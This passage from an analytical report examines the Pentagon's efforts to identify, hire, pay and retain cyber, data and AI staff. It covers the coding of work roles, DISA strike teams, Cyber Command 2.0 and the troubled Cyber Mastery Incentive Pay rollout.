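Once the roles exist, the services have to assign the codes to actual posts and people. Alfredo Rodriguez, the official in charge of the CIO's workforce data, wrote in his Signal article *Powering the Cyber Force Through Data* that the first round of coding took five years. He also forecast that a readiness report in February 2026 would cover four of the framework's seven groups, or about 90 percent of the workforce. His later slides, in Isnor's June 2026 *DOD 8140 Deep Dive*, show that the report covered three groups. Those groups contain 133,000 people, and the services reported on 92,000 of them, about half of the total workforce of some 175,000. Signal published the forecast without anything to help readers judge how likely it was.

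The figures for AI staff are even less reliable. Department of Defense slides from March 2026 put data and AI at 2 percent of the cyber workforce and software engineering at 6 percent. By June, Rodriguez put them at 8 percent and 3.4 percent. These percentages imply that the number of data and AI staff rose from about 3,500 to 14,000 in three months. The Pentagon cannot have hired that many people so fast. More likely, the services had assigned codes to staff who already did the work, or the two sets of slides counted different things. An official quoted in *Transforming the Cyber Workforce*, a discussion hosted by the Air & Space Forces Association, described "significant growth" in coded posts and personnel after a first attempt at coding.

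The GAO, Congress's audit office, had earlier found that the Pentagon had not finished defining and identifying its AI workforce. In June 2026, Rodriguez still listed assigning codes to data, AI and software roles as future work. Part of the difficulty is that the services had their own terms for these roles first. Semper Admin Portal's *Data and AI Workforce Roles*, a guide for Marines, lists 14 data roles and 7 AI roles under the Corps's own order, alongside the Pentagon's 11.

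### One system for everybody?

The services also keep their qualification records in different ways. Isnor's March slides list the Army and Air Force as collecting them by "manual" methods. The Navy and Marine Corps use a system called Jupiter, Cyber Command uses another, and several defence agencies use Cyberstar, the product of the summit's premier sponsor. Against this background, the service information chiefs asked that month for a single talent management system, which Gorak promised to build if his boss's priorities allowed.

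Barry Tanner, the Navy's acting CIO, told the panel that a new system would not fix bad records. Whatever the Pentagon builds will depend on data from the services, he said, so "we have to make sure that our data is good," SIGNAL Media reported. Although the Pentagon's analytics platform already combines ten service personnel systems and calculates more than 50 measures from them, the count of AI staff quadrupled in a season. Keith Hardiman of the Air Force told the same panel that he wanted to automate his department's talent system within the year. If he succeeds, the Pentagon may have to replace that system too.

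The closest thing to a follow-up is a plan for a shared learning management system, which delivers courses and records who has taken them. In May 2026 the CIO's office started a 90-day "tiger team" to survey the existing learning systems, decide which to merge, and produce a final plan by August. AFCEA promises an update on implementing the system at the April 2027 summit, so the project seems to have survived. The system would make training records easier to compare, but it would not by itself help the services find people and place them in suitable jobs, which the talent management system Gorak promised would also have to do.

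Air Force officials had hoped to use AI for this kind of placement. In the 2023 talk, Beauchamp imagined software that would compare applicants with 75 years of personnel records to predict who would make a good airman, and suggest the best next assignment for those already serving. Col. Joy Kaczor, speaking beside him, wanted airmen to see openings that matched their skills, as they would on LinkedIn. Software that learns from old records may favour people who resemble those the Air Force promoted in the past. A more immediate obstacle was that, as Kaczor admitted, "we still use spreadsheets."

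## Why does the Pentagon lose technical talent to industry, and what is it doing about it?

Officials have given Signal four main reasons the Pentagon struggles to keep technical staff: contractors offer more attractive jobs, government pay is inflexible, training is slow and fragmented, and many assignments waste people's skills. The Pentagon has responded with faster hiring, a new way of developing cyber specialists, and a bonus scheme that almost cut some troops' pay. There is good evidence that industry pays more and that the military often misuses its experts. But nobody knows how many AI and software specialists leave for industry, because the Pentagon doesn't keep a comprehensive record of who leaves or why.

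### Four explanations

Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told an AFCEA summit in August 2026 that young people see government employees, who wear blue badges, doing "the exact same work" as contractors, who wear green ones. They find the contractor's job more appealing, he said, and "the mission only goes so far". *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had rebranded the CDAO as the SIO by late November.

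Someone who leaves a government job for a contractor may still do Pentagon work. The Pentagon then keeps the person's skills but loses an employee who could supervise contractors. The Department of Defense counts about 70,000 contractors in its cyber workforce, in addition to about 171,000 troops and civilians.

Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's acting deputy CIO, told the March 2026 summit that he wanted more flexibility in pay, SIGNAL Media reported, but the article does not specify which rules prevented this. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, blamed older training models that were fragmented, took too long and did not build deep skills, according to SIGNAL Media.

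Winston Beauchamp of the Air Force offered a fourth explanation in his 2023 talk at an AFCEA event. Some people receive thousands of hours of training and then go to jobs that use little of it, he said, and "we tend to lose them faster". If he is right, the Air Force could keep more of its experts by giving them jobs that use their training, even without raising their pay.

### How much does pay matter?

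The Pentagon pays less than industry, but the size of the gap for AI staff is uncertain. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*, by the AI policy advocacy group ARI, uses the example of a hypothetical data science graduate with a $145,000 offer from a mid-tier technology firm. The Pentagon's entry-level post pays $55,000, or 38 percent as much. These figures are not averages. ARI also cites interviews by the research organization RAND with private-sector recruiters, one of whom said their company paid software engineers more than the law lets the government pay its senior executives. According to Breaking Defense, some cyber operators who left the military out of frustration doubled or tripled their pay.

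Vice Adm. Heidi Berg, the head of the Navy's Fleet Cyber Command, accepts that the military will never match the best industry salaries. In DefenseScoop's *‘The fight is on’*, she recalled talking to a young non-commissioned officer who was leaving for a company, and realizing that the Navy could not compete with the pay. But the sailor had already served for almost ten years, which she saw as a reasonable return on the training, and she thought that movement between government and industry was good for national security.

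The Pentagon already has some freedom over civilian pay. Its Cyber Excepted Service, a separate personnel system for cyber staff, allows recruitment and retention bonuses of 25 percent of basic pay. The defence act for fiscal 2026 allows up to 500 new posts for highly skilled cyber experts, and pay of up to 1.5 times a cabinet secretary's top basic rate. The department's slides list these powers but not how many people have benefited.

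Bonuses for uniformed personnel have a mixed record. The services spent at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses from 2017 to 2021, but officials told the GAO that they still had trouble keeping qualified people, according to Real Clear Defense's *Generating and Retaining Premier Cyber Warriors* (2026). Still, more people might have left without the bonuses.

Interviews from 2022 support Beauchamp's explanation. *DOD's Emerging Digital Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner, 2023), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the research company MITRE, draws on interviews with more than 25 people in 16 military organizations. According to one interviewee, surveys had found that people stayed for the quality of the work, not for money, and specialists left when they arrived at a command that had no idea how to use them. Another described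 an officer who was willing to risk his career to continue his digital work, but his superiors made him a department head. In one specialty, poor access to data and IT was a major reason to leave.

A 2021 study from the same two institutions had already found that people with AI training lacked a clear career path and chances to use their skills. Gehlhaus and colleagues found the same problem a year later and heard that some of the best junior officers had left because of it. They selected people running or working on digital projects, so most of what they learned about people who left came from colleagues who had stayed. Still, their account matches what happened to Kessel Run's coders. The Army and Navy have since created AI and robotics careers that might help, but it is too early to tell whether people will stay in them.

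### Hiring on the spot

DISA has concentrated on the candidates it loses during hiring. Under its old process, managers wrote a job description, the personnel office posted it, and staff sifted through dozens of résumés to fill one post. Stanton, DISA's director, said at the March summit that this took about six months, and by then the talented applicants had taken jobs elsewhere.

His alternative is the "strike team", a group of technical experts and personnel specialists who go to job fairs and college graduations together. According to SIGNAL Media, a candidate first talks to an expert who knows the vacant job and can judge the candidate's skills in conversation. If the expert thinks the candidate is suitable, they go to a personnel specialist, who completes the paperwork and makes a job offer conditional on a security clearance and other checks. Recruiters have a further advantage at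 graduations because DISA, the National Security Agency and others have reviewed the universities' courses.

DISA made 47 conditional offers at the first event, and 32 people joined within three weeks, far sooner than the Pentagon's 75-day average for civilian cyber jobs. They started so quickly that many probably already had clearances, which would mean they came from the military, its contractors or another agency. Of the 57 people who started on one day in late April, 25 had apparently worked at DISA before. Strike teams may be filling DISA's vacancies partly with people who were already doing government work. That would help DISA, which had 61 open posts in March, but the Pentagon as a whole would gain fewer people than DISA hired.

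CyberCorps, a separate route, pays for up to three years of a student's cybersecurity education, and the student then works for the government for the same length of time. DISA wanted its 32 scholars for a data analytics team, according to SIGNAL Media, so this is one of the few schemes in Signal's coverage that clearly recruits data staff. DISA had 800 applicants for those places, so it can attract students, but it will be harder to keep them once they have completed their required service and can take a job in industry.

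In June 2026 the Pentagon also advertised for a "War Force" of young recruits who would spend two years helping it adopt AI (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). It offered them access to policymaking and work of national importance. This appeals to the same sense of mission that Stanley thinks has limits, but two years is much less to ask than a career.

### Cyber Command 2.0

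Cyber Command 2.0 is Sutton's plan for the people who conduct military operations in cyberspace. She told Congress that the department had had trouble recruiting them, training them and keeping the most experienced, who had lucrative offers from companies (Sutton (2026), in *On CYBERCOM Posture*). The plan has three aims:

- **Mastery:** operators should be able to develop their skills for years "without having to hang up their keyboard to get promoted", as Sutton put it at the March summit.
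- **Specialization:** training should differ by job, so that some people become experts in cloud systems, others in industrial controls and others in AI.
- **Agility:** commanders should be able to form teams for particular missions and adapt quickly to new threats and tools.

Three new organizations are supposed to carry this out. One recruits and retains people, another provides advanced training, and the third brings operators and companies together to build and test tools. Sutton's staff are also developing an aptitude test to match recruits with jobs, according to AFCEA's *Cyber Talent a Priority for the Department of War*. She expects AI to take over some lower-risk work, which would leave operators more time for their specialties.

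The first aim responds to the complaints that Gehlhaus and colleagues heard. But the armed services, not Cyber Command, control promotions and postings, and they have often spent years training operators only to move them to other work. Adm. Michael Gilday, a former head of the Navy, has admitted that he gave the readiness of cyber forces less attention than that of ships and aircraft. Some critics therefore want a separate Cyber Force with its own recruiting and careers. Sutton says her plan would work whether or not one is created.

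The talent organization held its first hiring event on July 27, 2026, near Fort Meade in Maryland. More than 300 people came, and Cyber Command had more than 100 open posts. Candidates first took a 30-to-45-minute AI-guided assessment, which matched them to a work role and gave hiring managers a score before the interview. People completed more than 1,700 of these assessments before the event, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM’s new Cyber Talent Management Organization hosts inaugural hiring event* (2026). The organization's director, Marilyn Brown, said success would mean making offers on the spot, but the command's announcement, published eleven days later, doesn't include the number of offers or hires. The organization is also working with the CIO's office on a paid 12-month apprenticeship that leads to civilian cyber jobs.

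### The bonus that threatened a pay cut

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, the financial part of Cyber Command 2.0. AFCEA's *Pentagon Establishes New Cyber Workforce Incentive Framework* described two layers of pay, one for troops who reach a basic, senior or master level of skill and one for demanding duties such as instructing. The article relied on the press release and quoted Sutton's boast that her team had done in 60 days what normally takes years. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon announces ‘Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay’* (2026) pointed out that the announcement didn't say how much anyone would earn or how to qualify. A former congressional staff member told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had requested $103 million for cyber incentive pay in fiscal 2027.

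The rush to introduce the new pay soon caused trouble. The services got their instructions only three weeks before it was due to replace their own bonuses on October 1. Lawrence (2026), in *The Pentagon’s new cyber mastery incentive model promised a ‘new era.’*, found internal documents showing that some troops would lose between $100 and $1,000 a month. The Army's top cyber officer sent commanders talking points, including a suggestion to discuss loans with worried soldiers.

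Two weeks later, the head of Army Cyber Command said nobody would lose pay (Ceder, 2026, *‘Nobody’s losing pay’*). That is true for a year. *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo that lets eligible troops receive the old or the new pay, whichever is higher, until September 30, 2027. After that, their pay will depend on their skill level and duties. The Pentagon said more than 21 percent of the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that conduct Cyber Command's operations, had earned higher qualifications since June and would get raises. The scheme may be encouraging people to train, though some would have qualified anyway. It is too early to know whether it will encourage them to stay.

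The scheme will do little for AI staff because it covers none of the Pentagon's 11 data and AI work roles. The five roles it does cover are cyberspace operator, exploitation analyst, capabilities developer (who writes software), host analyst and network analyst.

### Is there a shortage?

In June 2025, Mark Gorak of the CIO's office said the Pentagon was short of more than 20,000 cyber professionals, 7,000 of them in essential positions, according to a Defense Department news article. On May 1, AFCEA's Signal had published "Is the Cyber Workforce Shortage a Myth?" *Unlocking Potential*, a later Signal analysis by Perez and Becker, quotes a passage from that article suggesting that poor salaries, unattractive locations and the demands of some jobs may keep qualified people away. If so, the country may have enough capable people but too few who want these jobs. Perez and Becker still accept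 that the shortage is severe, and they recommend more mentoring, which would help newcomers into the field but would not change the salaries or locations.

The Pentagon's March 2026 slides put the average civilian vacancy rate at 15.25 percent, but they also list 83,000 civilian posts and 75,000 civilians, which would make the rate just under 10 percent. The slide with those totals cites a 2024 source, so the figures may be from different dates. *Acknowledging the Realities of the Cyber Workforce*, an older Signal article, gave a vacancy rate of 25 percent for the whole department. Vacancies have probably fallen since then, but comparing the two rates doesn't show by how much, because the newer one leaves out military posts.

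Departures are even harder to interpret. According to the slides, 10,000 cyber professionals "transition" each year, or about 6 percent of the military and civilian total. The military normally uses that word for troops leaving the service, and if the slides do too, the figure is about 10 percent of those in uniform. The slides don't show how many went to industry. Stanton told Signal that DISA's retention was steady, which suggests no sudden exodus but doesn't show whether the usual level of departures is acceptable. He added that people left because they were ready for something new, not because they were unhappy.

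In his War on the Rocks essay *The Pentagon Still Cannot Manage Cyber Talent at Scale. Here's the Fix* (2026), retired Navy psychologist Henry Phillips argues that the military already has decent scholarships, tests and qualifications, but cannot connect people's test scores and training with their later performance and decisions to stay. Some training takes nearly two years, so a late dropout is expensive. The Pentagon has also never checked whether the credentials it requires predict good work.

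Phillips wants a shared data system that would make those connections, which goes further than the talent management system Gorak promised in March. He acknowledges that his company has a commercial interest in the answer. Officials now choose between bonuses, different postings and more interesting work largely by guesswork. Better records could show which of these keeps people longest, though they would not raise salaries.

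### Losses the Pentagon caused itself

A hiring freeze and federal job cuts also left the Pentagon short of technical staff. The Pentagon froze civilian hiring on February 18, 2025, and did not exempt all cyber, data, AI and software roles until September 10. The freeze kept three newly hired data experts from joining a DISA task force, and three more from the agency's headquarters also could not join, according to AFCEA's *DISA's New Task Force Aims To Operationalize Data*. Jerusha Cooper, the technical director of DISA Global, said the team had also lost talent to the recent federal job cuts and that contractors were helping to keep the work going.

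In 2025 the Pentagon approved about 53,200 applications to resign with pay through September, and it hired about 59,500 fewer civilians than in recent years, according to GAO figures reported by MeriTalk. Its civilian workforce shrank by about 10 percent, and it did not consistently analyse the effects on readiness (Lyskawa, 2026, *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts*). These totals cover every kind of civilian job, so the number of technical experts among them is unknown. Any experts who resigned and then joined a software company would look like losses to industry, even though the government had paid them to leave.

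### The missing figures on AI staff

Most of these numbers describe the whole cyber workforce, of which data and AI staff make up only 2 percent, according to the March slides. If a quarter of them left in one year, the overall departure rate would rise by only half a percentage point, too little to notice in the total.

The Pentagon cannot calculate a separate rate at which AI staff leave until it knows who they are. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made three recommendations for identifying and planning this workforce, and all three were still open in September 2025. The Pentagon had said it would finish assigning codes to AI roles by September 2026 and complete the remaining steps by March 2027, but that it needed more money. Complete codes would show how many AI staff had left, but not why. To learn that, the Pentagon would have to ask them, and record where they went and what they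 would earn there.

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a GAO audit's finding that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. That vacancy rate is far higher than the average for civilian cyber jobs, but it covers only ten posts, and the vacancies do not prove that anyone left for industry. The hiring freeze, the resignations or a low priority for the office's work could also explain them.
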